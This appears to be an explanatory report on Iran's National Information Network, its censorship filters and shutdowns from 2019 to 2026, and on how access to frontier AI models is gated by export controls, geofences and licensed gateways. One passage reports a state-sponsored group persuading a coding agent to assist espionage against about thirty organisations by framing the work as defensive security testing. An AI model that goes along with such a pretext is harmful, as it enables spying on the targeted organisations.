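# Iran's National Information Network and the Gating of Access to Frontier AI Models

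## What it means to put a gate on a network or an AI model

The National Information Network (NIN) is Iran's state-run domestic network. It keeps government and other critical services working inside the country while the state controls, and at times cuts, connections abroad. Those connections pass through gateways, where traffic moves from one network to another and an operator can inspect, admit or drop it. Except during shutdowns, Iranian authorities used to leave the public connected and block particular foreign sites. In 2026 they moved towards admitting only particular users and services.

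Access to the most capable AI models is now controlled in a similar way. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. Most people use these models over the internet, on servers owned by the developer or a cloud company. American developers refuse users from certain countries and limit some models to approved organisations. In June 2026 the US government told Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use its two most advanced systems.

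A state might want all use of a frontier model on its territory to pass through an operator it has licensed, so that it can monitor that use or give the country supplying the model a single party to hold accountable. What the state would need, and what Iran's experience shows about its chances, depend largely on what an operator at each point between the user and the model can learn about a request, so it helps to follow one along that path.

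### One request from a phone to a foreign server

A user in Tehran types a question into the app of an American chatbot. The phone has an IP address, a number that tells other machines where to send their replies. Registries assign these numbers in blocks to network operators, so an address usually reveals its country. The chatbot's server has an IP address too, but the app holds only the server's name. To turn the name into a number, the phone queries the Domain Name System (DNS). Bazoobandi explains in *The Architecture of Iran's Digital Repression* that Iranian authorities can interfere at this step by configuring DNS servers to return a false address, so the user gets an error page or no response.

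Once the phone has the right address, it sends out its data in small packets. The internet consists of separate networks, which use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to one another which addresses they can reach. An announcement means only that a path exists. Iran's domestic operators depend on a state company for their links abroad, and that company can discard packets while leaving the announcements up. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka (2026), in *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran*, found that 80 to 88 per cent of Iranian address blocks were still announced to the world during the shutdowns of 2022 and 2026. Yet in January 2026, 98 per cent of the Iranian machines normally visible from outside the country disappeared from view.

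If the packets get through, the phone and server set up encryption using the Transport Layer Security (TLS) standard, after which anyone between them sees scrambled data. But the opening message usually carries the server's name unencrypted. Deep packet inspection (DPI) looks beyond a packet's address and reads its contents for details like this. Bazoobandi describes how Iran's monitoring system picks out the name of a banned site and cuts the connection.

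A virtual private network (VPN) also hides the name. It wraps the whole exchange, including the DNS lookup, in a second layer of encryption and sends it to a server elsewhere, which passes it on. The border operator sees only a connection to a VPN server, and the chatbot company sees a request that seems to come from that server's location. But a censor can drop VPN traffic without being able to read it. According to Bazoobandi, Iran has at times let through only DNS lookups and ordinary or encrypted web traffic, which disables most VPNs.

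The chatbot's server decrypts the request when it arrives. The company then has the question, the account that sent it, any payment details on that account and the apparent IP address. No one else on the route has had all of this information.

### Rules for deciding who gets through

A blocklist admits everything that isn't on it, while an allowlist admits only what is. In practice, they differ most in how they treat things nobody has considered yet. A new website or VPN server gets past a blocklist until an official adds it, but an allowlist keeps it out until an official approves it. An allowlist of people also requires a reliable way to identify who is behind each connection, which Iran already had. ASL19's *From Blackout to Whitelist* (2026) connects the country's shift to an allowlist with two databases, SHAHKAR and HAMTA, that the government uses to track people's identities and devices.

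A geofence restricts a service according to where the user appears to be, usually judged by IP address. In October 2026, Iranians who opened ChatGPT got a message that their country was not supported. Gooya News, in *اختلال دسترسی ایرانی‌ها به چت‌جی‌پی‌تی* (2026), relayed a report from the Iranian agency Fars. According to Fars, American AI services had blocked Iranian users from the beginning, but Iran's communications ministry had been getting them past the block by methods in the network infrastructure, and those methods now seemed to have stopped working. The Iranian government, which runs one of the strictest border gates in the world, had therefore been helping its residents get past a foreign one.

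A licence is official permission to do what the law otherwise forbids. A state may license the operator that carries a service to its residents. It may also require the supplier to hold an export licence, which permits sending controlled goods, software or technology abroad or to foreign persons. Under the American "deemed export" rule, as Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States is treated as having exported it to that person's home country.

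Tiered access gives users different levels of access depending on their status, whether they have been vetted, or what they pay. OpenAI, for instance, runs a scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber for security specialists. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence institute RUSI, accepts that there are good reasons to grade access to the most capable models. Its criticism concerns accountability: who sets the tiers, whether they publish their criteria, and what someone excluded from a tier can do about it. These questions apply at least as much to a national operator, because a customer it turns away cannot go to a competitor.

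### Using a model and holding a copy of it

The user in Tehran sent a question to someone else's machine. Software does this through an application programming interface (API). With API access, users send requests to a model on the provider's servers but never receive the model itself. The model consists of its weights, the billions of numbers produced by training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy without the provider.

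Access through an API and access to a model's weights need different controls. A provider can refuse an API request at any time, even from a long-standing customer, but it can withhold weights only before the file leaves its servers. Rozenshtein notes that a legal control on weights alone would not affect ordinary API customers, because the weights stay on the company's servers. It would instead restrict the company's own foreign employees. The June 2026 order went further and covered use of the running service. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, call this a shift from controlling things to controlling relationships. Cold War export controls, by contrast, covered machines and blueprints.

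Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. The best of these open-weight models come from China, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a personal computer, so a state that controls the supply of advanced chips keeps some influence over who can run it. But most governments can afford the hardware. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that domestic infrastructure for serving open-weight or licensed models to government and critical services would cost between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars. They advise states that depend on foreign models to keep lawfully obtained weights and the capacity to serve them, because a distribution channel may close. Controlling API traffic is not enough for a state that wants every use of AI to go through one operator, because anyone with the weights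 and enough hardware can run a model independently.

### Where a gate can stand

The obvious place for a gate is the user's national border. The operator of a border gateway can see the traffic's destination address, often the server's name, and how much data passes and when, but encryption prevents it from reading the question or the answer. It can therefore block a chatbot entirely, but it cannot let through a student's essay while stopping a request for malware. If a provider serves a weak model and a strong one from the same server name, the operator has no ready way to tell them apart. Woodward and Rogoyski use two terms from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. The chokepoint effect is the power of a state at the hub of a network to cut others off, and the panopticon effect is its power to monitor what passes through. Encryption prevents much of the monitoring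 at a border, but a state can still cut off access.

A provider has both powers. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a campaign in which, by its attribution, a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's coding agent to spy on roughly thirty organisations. No border gateway could have detected that in encrypted traffic. But the group had persuaded the agent to cooperate by describing the work as defensive security testing, so reading the content did not immediately reveal its purpose. An account also does not reliably show its owner's nationality. After the June 2026 order, Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones, and it switched both models off for everyone.

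Intermediaries operate between the border and the provider, and what they know depends on their business. A telecom operator knows the subscriber and the device. A cloud company that resells a model knows its business customer, the contract and the bills, and may also handle the content. A data centre operator knows who rents its chips, but not necessarily what they compute. Governments have begun to use this knowledge. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a November US rule, requires data centres, among others, to find out whether persons from certain restricted countries own or control their customers.

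An intermediary can also become the only means of access. The South China Morning Post reported that after OpenAI blocked its API in unsupported countries, Microsoft's Azure cloud was the only legitimate way for individuals in mainland China to use OpenAI's models, until Microsoft limited the service there to enterprise customers, citing local regulatory requirements. Such access lasts only as long as the provider itself has permission to offer the model. In June 2026, businesses that used Anthropic's models through the large cloud platforms lost access when everyone else did because, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out, the legal duty fell on the model's supplier.

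Iran restricts what its own residents can reach, while the US measures restrict whom a domestic company may serve. Iran's government has authority over Iranian telecom operators and subscribers but not over OpenAI, so it can block ChatGPT but cannot make OpenAI serve Iranians. The US government can give orders to Anthropic, but it has little power over a customer abroad who misstates their location, and it has to rely on the company to determine who is foreign.

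### The licensed national gateway

A licensed national gateway is a state-authorised operator through which all of a country's access to a given foreign service must pass. The provider would need an allowlist that accepted requests from the operator and refused all others from that country. Since people can disguise where they are, the state would probably also want its border gateways to block direct traffic to the provider and as many VPNs as it could find. The operator would need to know who its customers were. Their encrypted connections would also have to end at the operator, because otherwise it would learn little more than a border gateway does.

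As of December 2026, no state appears to have adopted such a gateway for frontier AI, and no government or research institute appears to have proposed one. A few existing arrangements include parts of it.

China comes closest, though for cloud services in general. Its rules reserve the necessary telecom permits for locally registered companies with less than 50 per cent foreign investment, so a Chinese company, 21Vianet, operates Azure there using technology licensed from Microsoft. This arrangement covers only Microsoft's cloud, and other providers have to find their own partners. JD Supra's *AI Trends For 2026* describes similar pressure to form partnerships in AI, because although China does not expressly prohibit foreign services, only an entity based in China can make the required algorithm filings.

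The Canadian government gained access to Anthropic's cybersecurity model, Claude Mythos Preview, through its national cybersecurity agency when Anthropic expanded access from about 50 organisations to roughly 200, according to BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic's powerful Mythos model*. The agency holds this access for the government's own use, and Canadian companies do not have to go through the agency to use AI.

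Russia considered a border rule and then dropped it. In March 2026, Osborn reported for Reuters that the Ministry for Digital Development had proposed rules that would let Moscow ban or restrict tools such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. The bill that the State Duma adopted on 8 July no longer contained the ban on cross-border AI or the accompanying concept of "trusted models", according to the law firm Denuo (2026).

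The nearest American idea is a list of countries or organisations. CEPA's *US AI Export Controls Cause Furor* reports that at the G7 summit in June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested privileged access to the latest models for "trusted partners". A partner government could in principle become the channel for its whole country, but the suggestion does not require this. In Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, asked for such partners to help set the standards rather than have them imposed from outside. ControlAI, a campaign group, has proposed licences for large computing facilities, which would check their customers, and for applications built on licensed models. Its scheme spreads the checking over many companies and has no single national entry point.

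The comparison with Iran's network seems equally untried. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* likens American control over model access to Iran's position at the Strait of Hormuz, a shipping lane. Those who expect other governments to learn from the NIN are thinking of censorship. Amir Rashidi of the Miaan Group, a digital security organisation that works on Iran, argues in RFE/RL's *Iran Is Aiming To Use Chinese Technology To Permanently Throttle Internet Access* that the Iranian system is cheaper and easier to copy than China's because Iran has added restrictions to its existing infrastructure.

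## How Iran routes its traffic through state gateways

Iran's communications ministry first proposed a national network in 2005, after the number of Iranians online had grown almost tenfold in five years. The idea gained support after the disputed presidential election of 2009, when protesters used Facebook and Twitter to organise and document police violence. O'Neil (2025) reports in *Iran's Digital Fortress* that the authorities blocked both sites and slowed connections, with limited success because so many people used VPNs. Officials then began promoting a "halal internet", in which domestic services would replace foreign platforms. Construction formally began in 2013, and investment in domestic digital infrastructure has since reached at least $6 billion.

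An early version of the National Information Network was already running by 2012, when the internet analyst Doug Madory and the researcher Collin Anderson mapped it using servers inside Iran. Madory (2026) recalls in *From Stealth Blackout to Whitelisting* that Iranian operators were routing traffic among themselves to addresses beginning with 10, which internet standards reserve for private use. Routers on the public internet do not carry traffic to those addresses, so people elsewhere in Iran could connect to a machine that had only such an address, but people abroad could not. O'Neil notes that in 2010 American sanctions stopped US companies from hosting sites ending in .ir, so the owners had to find servers in Iran.

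The government says the NIN protects the country from attack and from dependence on foreign suppliers, and gives Iranians "safe" content. Critics see it as a system of censorship. Freedom House's *Iran* describes a government that makes the global internet harder and more expensive to use, and pushes people towards a domestic version that it can monitor. The two accounts differ more about why Iran built the network than about what it does. A network that can keep banks and ministries working if an enemy cuts Iran off from the global internet can also keep them working if the government does so itself.

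The record so far supports the critics. *How Iran's National Information Network Works* (2026), an analysis of the project's design documents from 2017 and 2020, compares the targets set for March 2026 with what Iran had achieved shortly beforehand. Iran had largely met the targets for monitoring, control and running without outside links, but had missed many of those for development and quality of service. Every nationwide shutdown up to January 2026 coincided with mass protests, except the one in June 2025.

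### Who gives the orders

The Supreme Council of Cyberspace (SCC) sets internet policy and adopted both design documents. Ali Khamenei, then supreme leader, created the council in the early 2010s as a rival authority to the communications ministry. The president chairs it, but as New Lines Magazine's *Iran's Internet Blackout Was Decades in the Making* points out, the elected government has no advantage there in numbers or influence.

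The Supreme National Security Council (SNSC), Iran's highest security body, decides on internet shutdowns. *How Iran's National Information Network Works* reports that the SNSC and its subordinate bodies assess the threat and set a security level, which determines how much access to withdraw. They can withdraw access in one city or province, on mobile networks alone, or across the whole country. Some of these orders seem to have become routine. Miaan Group's *Iran's 'Stealth Blackout'* (2025), written with ASL19 and the outage monitor IODA, cites reports that by 2022 provincial security councils and the Interior Ministry could request temporary shutdowns.

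The Telecommunication Infrastructure Company (TIC), which operates the main gateway, carries out the orders at the border. The communications ministry owns TIC but has little say over when the gateway closes.

### From the subscriber to the border

In the design documents, the internet is one of several services the NIN can supply, and the NIN must keep working without it. A request from a phone starts in an access network, which belongs to a mobile operator or internet provider. Aggregation networks gather traffic from many access networks and pass it to the core network, which TIC manages. The secure border gateways are between the core network and the international links.

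A request for a domestic site doesn't have to travel as far as the state gateways. The plan puts data centres and content delivery networks, which keep copies of popular material close to users, near the edge of the network, so that data can pass between subscribers of different operators without crossing the core.

The plan also includes internal secure gateways in both the access networks and the core. Mobile operators, internet providers and data centres run some of them. An internal gateway can filter traffic between two points inside Iran, which does not pass through a border gateway, so the authorities can block a domestic service or restrict a single province without changing the filtering at the border.

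Shared services such as domain naming, cloud hosting, messaging and search run on top of the physical network. Online shops and map apps use these services but do not count as part of the NIN. An online shop can stay open during a shutdown only if everything it depends on, including DNS servers, is inside the country. The communications minister, Sattar Hashemi, has said the infrastructure is roughly 60 per cent operational, but O'Neil cautions that its true state is unclear.

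### Two gateways, TIC and IPM

Iran's internet has had two international gateways for decades, though people often describe it as having one. The Institute for Research in Fundamental Sciences (IPM) made the country's first international connection in the 1990s and still mainly serves universities and research institutes. The Telecommunication Infrastructure Company (TIC) became an internet carrier later and now handles the vast majority of international traffic. IPM's link is technically independent of TIC's, though Madory says it has never been free of state censorship and surveillance. Having two gateways lets the government treat academics and the public differently. In January 2026, for example, universities got service back through IPM for several hours while nearly everyone else remained offline.

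Describing Iran's international traffic as passing through two gateways is a slight simplification. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found that some networks that databases locate in Iran, including ArvanCloud's content delivery network, connect through foreign carriers and never cross TIC's gateway. Satellite terminals avoid both gateways. Ordinary home and mobile subscribers don't have these options, because domestic operators rely on TIC for their links abroad.

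### A request for a banned site

When a subscriber tries to open hrw.org, the website of Human Rights Watch, Iran's filters can block the request at several stages, each of which examines a different part of it. The largest set of measurements comes from *IRBlock* (Tai, Sengottuvelavan and colleagues, 2025), which relied on the filters also reacting to traffic entering Iran. Over two and a half months, the study sent banned domain names from abroad to all of Iran's roughly 11 million IP addresses and recorded which addresses drew forged replies. *I(ra)nconsistencies* (Lange, Niere and colleagues, 2025) tested traffic leaving Iran, sent from a rented server there to the researchers' own server in Germany.

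A browser first looks up a site's address through DNS. This lookup is usually unencrypted, so the filter can read the domain name, discard the query and send back a forged answer. For most banned names, the answer is an address such as 10.10.34.36, in the private range that Madory found Iranian operators using in 2012. The browser then loads a block page that is accessible only inside Iran.

This step blocks many sites that nobody chose to ban. Tai and colleagues found 3.3 million blocked domains, 1.7 million of which fell under rules that cover every name with a particular ending. One rule blocks all Israeli sites (.il), and another blocks everything under .com.mx, which Mexican companies use. In 2024 Lange and colleagues found that any name containing the letters "wpad" failed. Computers look up names beginning with those letters when they search for a proxy server on their own network.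 The researchers suspect that the censor wanted to stop those lookups and wrote the rule too broadly. The rule later disappeared.

The filter also intercepted lookups for 372 Google-related names, but it answered them all with the same real Google address. Lange and colleagues suggest that sending all this traffic to one address might make it easier to track or to cut off quickly, but they could not confirm either explanation.

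If the subscriber obtains the correct address another way, perhaps from an encrypted DNS service, the browser contacts the site itself. When the connection uses unencrypted HTTP, the filter reads the site's name and the path of the page in the first packet, and blocks a request by returning a "403 Forbidden" page in the site's place. A banned word in the path is enough to block a page, whatever the page is about, but the filter ignores the body of the message. Lange and colleagues got a request past the filter by writing the command GET as "gET". Only about 1 per cent of web requests from Iran to the American network company Cloudflare are still unencrypted, or 13 per cent with automated traffic included, so this filter matters less than it used to.

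Most sites now use TLS, so the filter can usually read only the site's name in the opening message. If that name is banned, the filter sends a forged instruction to close the connection. It has to block the whole site because it cannot see which page the subscriber wants. Tai and colleagues found that the HTTP and TLS filters now work on every port (the number that identifies which program a packet is for), whereas earlier studies had found them only on the standard ones. Moving a site to an unusual port therefore no longer evades the filters.

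A further filter sorts connections by protocol alone. It admits only DNS, HTTP and HTTPS (web traffic inside TLS), which disables most VPNs and also blocks SSH, which engineers use to manage distant servers. *Iran: A New Model for Censorship* (2020) reports that the filter appeared just before the elections of 21 February 2020, and *Detecting and Evading Censorship-in-Depth*, by Bock, Fax and colleagues, describes how Iran runs it alongside its standard filters. The filter did not apply everywhere. According to Lantern, a maker of circumvention tools, tests by Bock and colleagues on 20,000 popular sites triggered it reliably for about 18 per cent of addresses. It fully covered only two of Cloudflare's many address ranges.

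Iran treats traffic that uses UDP, which sends packets without first setting up a connection, more harshly. Many VPNs use UDP, and so does QUIC, a newer protocol for loading web pages. A censor can decrypt QUIC's opening message, but this takes considerable computing power, and dropping the packets takes less. Tai and colleagues found UDP disruption at 5.4 million Iranian addresses. The disruption affects ordinary web browsing as well as VPNs, although most browsers can fall back on TLS.

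The authorities can also slow a connection without blocking it. New Lines Magazine dates the widespread use of throttling to the 2009 protests, when it affected whole connections. In 2025, several VPN developers told Miaan Group that users could still reach their servers but that very little data got through. The authorities don't need to assess content to throttle a whole connection, so a video call to a relative abroad suffers as much as a protester's upload. Throttling is also harder to prove than blocking because the user sees only a bad connection.

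### Where the filters are

Researchers locate a filter using packet lifetimes. Every packet carries a counter, called its lifetime, which each router reduces by one, and the router that brings it to zero discards the packet. Lange and colleagues sent banned requests with a lifetime of one, then two, and so on until a forged reply came back. The lifetime at that point gave the number of steps to the filter. All the DNS and HTTP censorship they encountered happened at the last network node inside Iran, which suggests that the filters are at the border rather than with each internet provider.

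That is good evidence for one route out of the country. Lange and colleagues could not reproduce everything others had reported, and they suspect that different border nodes filter differently. Tai and colleagues identified three separate systems that send forged replies, each with its own list of banned names. One of them copies the query's remaining time to live (TTL) into its reply, so the reply may expire on its way back, which makes the filter seem farther away than it is. Lange and colleagues did not encounter that system, so it did not distort their result.

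Results also varied by network. Tai and colleagues provoked forged DNS replies at more than 98 per cent of the addresses of TCI, the largest fixed-line operator, but at less than 1 per cent of those of the mobile operators MCCI and Irancell. They suggest that some networks may be exempt. But mobile subscribers certainly experienced blocking in 2022. Because the probes came from abroad, the difference may come from the path that incoming traffic takes to those operators.

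### November 2019

The first large test of the NIN came in November 2019, when a rise in fuel prices set off protests across the country. The authorities began the internet shutdown on 15 November by ordering each internet provider and mobile operator to disconnect its own network. According to Miaan Group, the mobile networks went first, the process took more than 24 hours, and international traffic fell to about 5 per cent of normal.

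Many operators disconnected by withdrawing their BGP announcements, which left networks abroad with no path to them. Madory reported at the time that others left their announcements in place and blocked the traffic instead. Routing records are consistent with the use of both methods. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found that the share of Iranian address blocks announced to the world fell from 85.1 per cent to 54.7 per cent at the lowest point they sampled.

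Security forces killed at least 323 people in five days, and the shutdown kept most information about events from getting out. *How Iran's National Information Network Works*, written by someone who was in Iran at the time, recalls that even domestic services worked only now and then. Google would not load, but typing the letter D into the browser brought up Digikala, an Iranian online shop. The economy could not withstand a long disconnection. Access returned gradually, which may be why estimates of the shutdown's length range from six days to almost two weeks.

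Two weeks after the cut, Khamenei wrote to President Hassan Rouhani and gave the communications ministry two months to produce a plan for expanding the NIN. The letter's stated aim was to protect the country against being cut off from abroad, although Iran's own government had imposed the recent cut. Khamenei wanted a domestic search engine, a national messaging platform, data centre services and a national operating system. Hackers leaked the letter in 2022.

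During the 2022 protests, the authorities cut international access on mobile networks for about 13 days, from late afternoon until midnight, when people were most likely to be on the streets. They left most fixed lines connected, which cost the economy less than a full shutdown because businesses with a fixed line could keep working.

### The "stealth" blackout of June 2025

Israel began air strikes on Iran on 13 June 2025. Connections deteriorated that morning, and the communications ministry announced temporary restrictions. Further restrictions followed on 17 June. A near-total shutdown began at about 12:50 UTC on 18 June, cutting traffic and connectivity to the outside world by about 90 per cent. Some networks began to recover early on 21 June, and the Internet Society dates full restoration to 25 June.

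A government spokesperson said the shutdown protected the country against cyberattacks, citing disruption at banks and a hacked cryptocurrency exchange. The spokesperson also said that the enemy controlled many of its drones over the internet, but the deputy communications minister, Ehsan Chitsaz, publicly disputed this because one drone that Iran had shot down used its own satellite link. The danger of cyberattack was real. *From .com to .gov* (2025), an essay based on direct experience of the blackout, describes attacks on banking, radar and communications, and treats the shutdown partly as an improvised defence by a country that sanctions had left dependent on insecure grey-market equipment. Even so, cutting 90 million people off from the foreign internet was a very broad response to attacks on particular systems.

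The most detailed technical evidence exists by luck. Researchers from Paderborn University were already testing Iran's filters when the war began. Anonymous, Niere and colleagues, in *Insights into an Iranian Internet Shutdown*, report how they sent requests containing 9,000 popular site names from a server in Iran to one of their own in Germany, which always returned the same known reply. If most attempts with a given name failed to bring back that reply, they counted the name as censored. They ran the test before the war, again in the days just before the cut, and once more when they regained access to the server on 25 June. These are the percentages of names that failed:

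| Protocol | Before the war | Just before the cut | After 25 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNS over UDP | 15.1 | 16.8 | 89.2 |
| DNS over TCP | 15.1 | 96.7 | 15.4 |
| HTTP | 15.3 | 19.2 | 15.7 |
| TLS | 15.0 | 17.3 | 15.2 |
| QUIC | 0.0 | 100 | 100 |

Two things had changed before the cut. QUIC had stopped working altogether, and so had nearly all DNS lookups over TCP, the connection-based alternative to UDP. The ordinary filters for HTTP and TLS had barely moved. Anonymous and colleagues take the changes to be preparations, and suggest that continuous measurement could give warning of future shutdowns. (They attribute the high figure for DNS over UDP afterwards to general instability in UDP traffic, since it did not depend on the name.)

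The study's main limitation is that it used a single server on a single network. The server was also unreachable from 18 to 25 June, so the results cover the lead-up to the blackout and its aftermath, but not the period in between.

The best measurements of the blackout come from outside Iran. For *Characterizing Iran's Phased National Internet Shutdown in 2025*, Cui and colleagues (2026) continuously scanned Iranian addresses to see which services answered, and compared the results with recent normal activity. They found disruption in 98 of the 100 largest networks and 49 of the 50 most common services. Two smaller, local disruptions preceded the blackout. Cui explains in *When Networks Stay Up, But Services Disappear* that these mainly affected DNS, time-keeping and VPN services, and that the damage later spread to web, email and file transfer. Scans from abroad measure only whether outsiders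 can reach a service in Iran, so they can't be used to determine what Iranians could open.

*Iran's Stealth Internet Blackout* (Aryapour, 2025) reports tests made inside Iran during the event, on fixed and mobile connections. The tests compared replies with those from servers abroad and used packet lifetimes to locate the interference. It appeared at the same step in the route on every provider tested, just beyond the Iranian gateways, and only DNS, HTTP and HTTPS got through. This would be the most direct evidence of a single enforcement point, but the paper does not give the number of connections, the dates of the tests or the sample sizes, and it cites the 2020 study of the protocol filter under the wrong title and with mostly the wrong authors. Its results are also hard to reconcile with Cloudflare's figures, because web traffic from Iran should not have disappeared on the evening of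 18 June if HTTPS connections were generally succeeding. The tests may have been run in the days before or after the full cut.

### How the routes stayed up

Iran's networks remained in the world's routing tables throughout the shutdowns. A carrier in Frankfurt would still send packets for Tehran to TIC, whose router could then discard them. A null route is a router setting that discards all packets for a given destination. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka conclude that TIC used null routes in 2022 and 2026. They did not sample routing during the June 2025 shutdown, so the use of null routes then is inferred from the same pattern of intact routes and missing traffic.

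Miaan Group named the event the "stealth blackout" because monitors that rely on routing data did not detect it. The name overstates how well hidden it was, since the group's chronology shows that IODA, Cloudflare and the network-monitoring company Kentik all detected the collapse on the day it happened.

Keeping the routes had a more practical advantage, because TIC could discard most packets and still forward a few. When Egypt withdrew its routes in January 2011, it completely cut off its government as well as its people. Miaan Group estimates that 3 to 10 per cent of Iran's international traffic continued in June 2025, and thinks this traffic probably served essential state functions and technical services that the NIN needed.

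### Why the cut was fast, and what had to come first

In June 2025 the government could cut traffic at TIC's gateway, which all the companies used, instead of waiting for dozens of them to act as it had in 2019. Web traffic from Iran began to fall at around midday UTC on 18 June and had stopped by 20:00. The cut took about eight hours, compared with more than a day in 2019. The companies were never likely to resist in any case. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) cites reports that the government controls all the major telecom operators in one way or another.

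Cui and colleagues see signs of distributed enforcement rather than a single switch, because networks lost and regained service at different times. TCI was among the first to recover, while the big mobile operators came back later. The design documents are consistent with both views, since they provide for border gateways under TIC and internal gateways run by the operators. A single authority could also have reopened networks one by one at the border. The measurements cannot distinguish between these possibilities, but the speed and breadth of the cut on 18 June are easier to explain if most of it happened at TIC.

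Cutting off the global internet quickly is useful only if the country can keep functioning without it. Opponents of censorship had long relied on a tactic they call collateral freedom, in which they put banned material on the same foreign cloud platforms that local businesses use, assuming the government would not dare to block them. Every bank or shop that moves to a domestic data centre weakens that protection. O'Neil cites estimates that a total shutdown without the NIN would cost $370 million a day. To reduce that cost, Iran needed its own data centres, exchange points where domestic networks could pass traffic to one another, and local replacements for foreign search, video and messaging services. The domestic network stayed connected throughout the June 2025 shutdown, unlike in 2019.

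People fleeing the cities got lost because Google Maps had stopped working. The authorities also blocked the text messages that foreign services send to confirm logins, so many users could not sign in to WhatsApp, Signal or Gmail and turned to domestic apps, which struggled with the extra traffic.

A government can cut everyone off without information about individual users, but it may need that information to make exceptions. During the June shutdown, one address for GitHub, a site where programmers share code, stayed open to anyone who knew about it, and Iranians used it to exchange reports about the shutdown. Iran needed its SHAHKAR and HAMTA databases to admit only chosen people, and both were in place before it turned to an allowlist in 2026.

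## The 2026 shutdowns and the change from blocklist to allowlist

In January 2026 the Iranian government disconnected almost everyone from the internet and then worked out whom and what to reconnect. When it cut international connections again at the end of February, it already had a list of exceptions. The second shutdown lasted nearly five times as long as the first.

### The cut of 8 January

Protests over the economy began on 28 December 2025. For the next ten days the authorities slowed or cut connections in parts of Tehran and several other cities, too locally to show up in national traffic figures. Looking back, Aceto and colleagues did find one early sign. By 4 January, web requests that Cloudflare's software attributed to people had fallen to about 35 per cent of their peak, while automated requests made up a growing share. A person gives up on a connection that keeps failing, but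 a program tries again. (A public holiday on 2 January may explain part of the drop.)

On 8 January the Supreme National Security Council ordered TIC to begin a nationwide shutdown, according to *Resilience Amid Isolation in Iran's 2026 Shutdown* (2026) by Filterwatch, Miaan Group's monitoring project. TIC started at 11:42 UTC by withdrawing the routes to 98.5 per cent of Iran's IPv6 space. IPv6 is the newer of the internet's two addressing systems, and Filterwatch thinks the aim was to push users onto the older one, IPv4, which Iran's inspection equipment handles better. Few people would have noticed, since Madory puts IPv6 at less than 1 per cent of the traffic entering Iran. IPv4 traffic began to collapse at 16:30 UTC, 8 p.m. in Tehran, and had almost stopped by 18:45.

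The authorities also blocked international calls. Prakash (2026) reports in *Iran's internet shutdown signals a new stage of digital isolation* that 92 million people were without internet and that phone and text services were limited.

As in June 2025, TIC left most of its IPv4 routes up and let a little traffic through. From 13 January, Madory saw traffic to TIC's own network rise and fall with the time of day. That network isn't normally a major destination, and he thinks approved people or services were using it as a relay.

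### Ten days or eighteen

Aceto and colleagues date the end of the January shutdown to the 18th, after ten days. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka date it to the 25th, and Filterwatch counts 18 days. The figures differ mainly because the sources define the end differently. On 18 January, Google Search and Google Images came back, but very little else did. Cloudflare (2026) recorded almost no traffic from Iran until 21 January, when a small amount returned for just over a day, and then again briefly on the 25th. Late on 26 January, large numbers of Iranian networks began responding to probes from abroad, and traffic recovered more fully the next day. For most people, then, the shutdown lasted about 18 days, although the government restored the first foreign services after ten.

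It is harder to establish whether the domestic network also failed. The network had stayed up in June 2025. Filterwatch and Madory both report that it went down in January 2026, and IODA's *A Comparative Look at Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026) relays the same report from Project Ainita, a group that follows Iran's networks. Ainita thought the shutdown looked rushed because it also disabled privileged users' SIM cards.

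No outside monitor can confirm this. IODA explains that measuring the domestic network requires running tests inside Iran, which the authorities would treat as sedition, and Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka state that they could not observe the network. Filterwatch cites a fall in the response rate of Iranian devices to 3 per cent, but IODA measured this with probes from abroad, which would have failed whether or not the domestic network was working.

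Users reported that text messaging returned on 15 and 16 January, and that domestic messaging apps and the ride-hailing service Snapp returned on about the 17th. But Filterwatch also describes a messaging app that ran on domestic infrastructure during the blackout and served hundreds of thousands of people. Domestic services probably failed for about a week, while parts of the underlying network either kept working or came back early enough for volunteers to use.

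### The partial return in February

Traffic on 12 February was 59 per cent of its level before the shutdown. Iranians could open Google, Gmail, GitHub, the app stores and ChatGPT, but YouTube use did not recover. Madory saw jagged traffic curves where he would expect smooth ones. TechRadar's *Not just censorship, it's digital isolation* (2026) reports that on 27 January he attributed them to a new filtering system that "can't keep up".

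The monitoring group NetBlocks announced in late January that Iran was now filtering by allowlist. Aceto and colleagues note that NetBlocks published no evidence for this, and they looked for some in data from OONI, a project whose volunteers test websites and apps from inside censored countries. WhatsApp had mostly worked before the shutdown and was completely blocked afterwards, which is equally consistent with an allowlist or a longer blocklist.

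According to ASL19, a leaked technical plan instructs staff to load signatures for banned protocols, enforce the national DNS, and filter domains and blocks of addresses, all before they reopen foreign access. The plan also recommends suspending IPv6 and UDP traffic in a crisis. The withdrawal of IPv6 on 8 January matches that advice, and in late May Cloudflare still saw practically no IPv6 addresses announced from Iran.

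### From 28 February to 26 May

American and Israeli air strikes on Iran began on 28 February. Most internet traffic stopped at 07:06 UTC that day, leaving less than 1 per cent of the normal level (Madory, 2026, *Internet and Airstrikes*). Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka put the shutdown at 86 days because they date it from 1 March, when their data first show a full collapse. Counted from 28 February to 26 May inclusive, it lasted 88 days.

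Very little traffic remained, but clearly more than in January. *Iran's Internet Blackout* (Madory, 2026) compares the first ten days of each shutdown. In January almost nothing got through, because the authorities had not yet set up a broad system of exceptions. By March they had one, and traffic from approved users grew through March and April. By mid-April this shutdown was the longest national one since Libya's in 2011, which lasted nearly six months in a country with a fifteenth of Iran's population.

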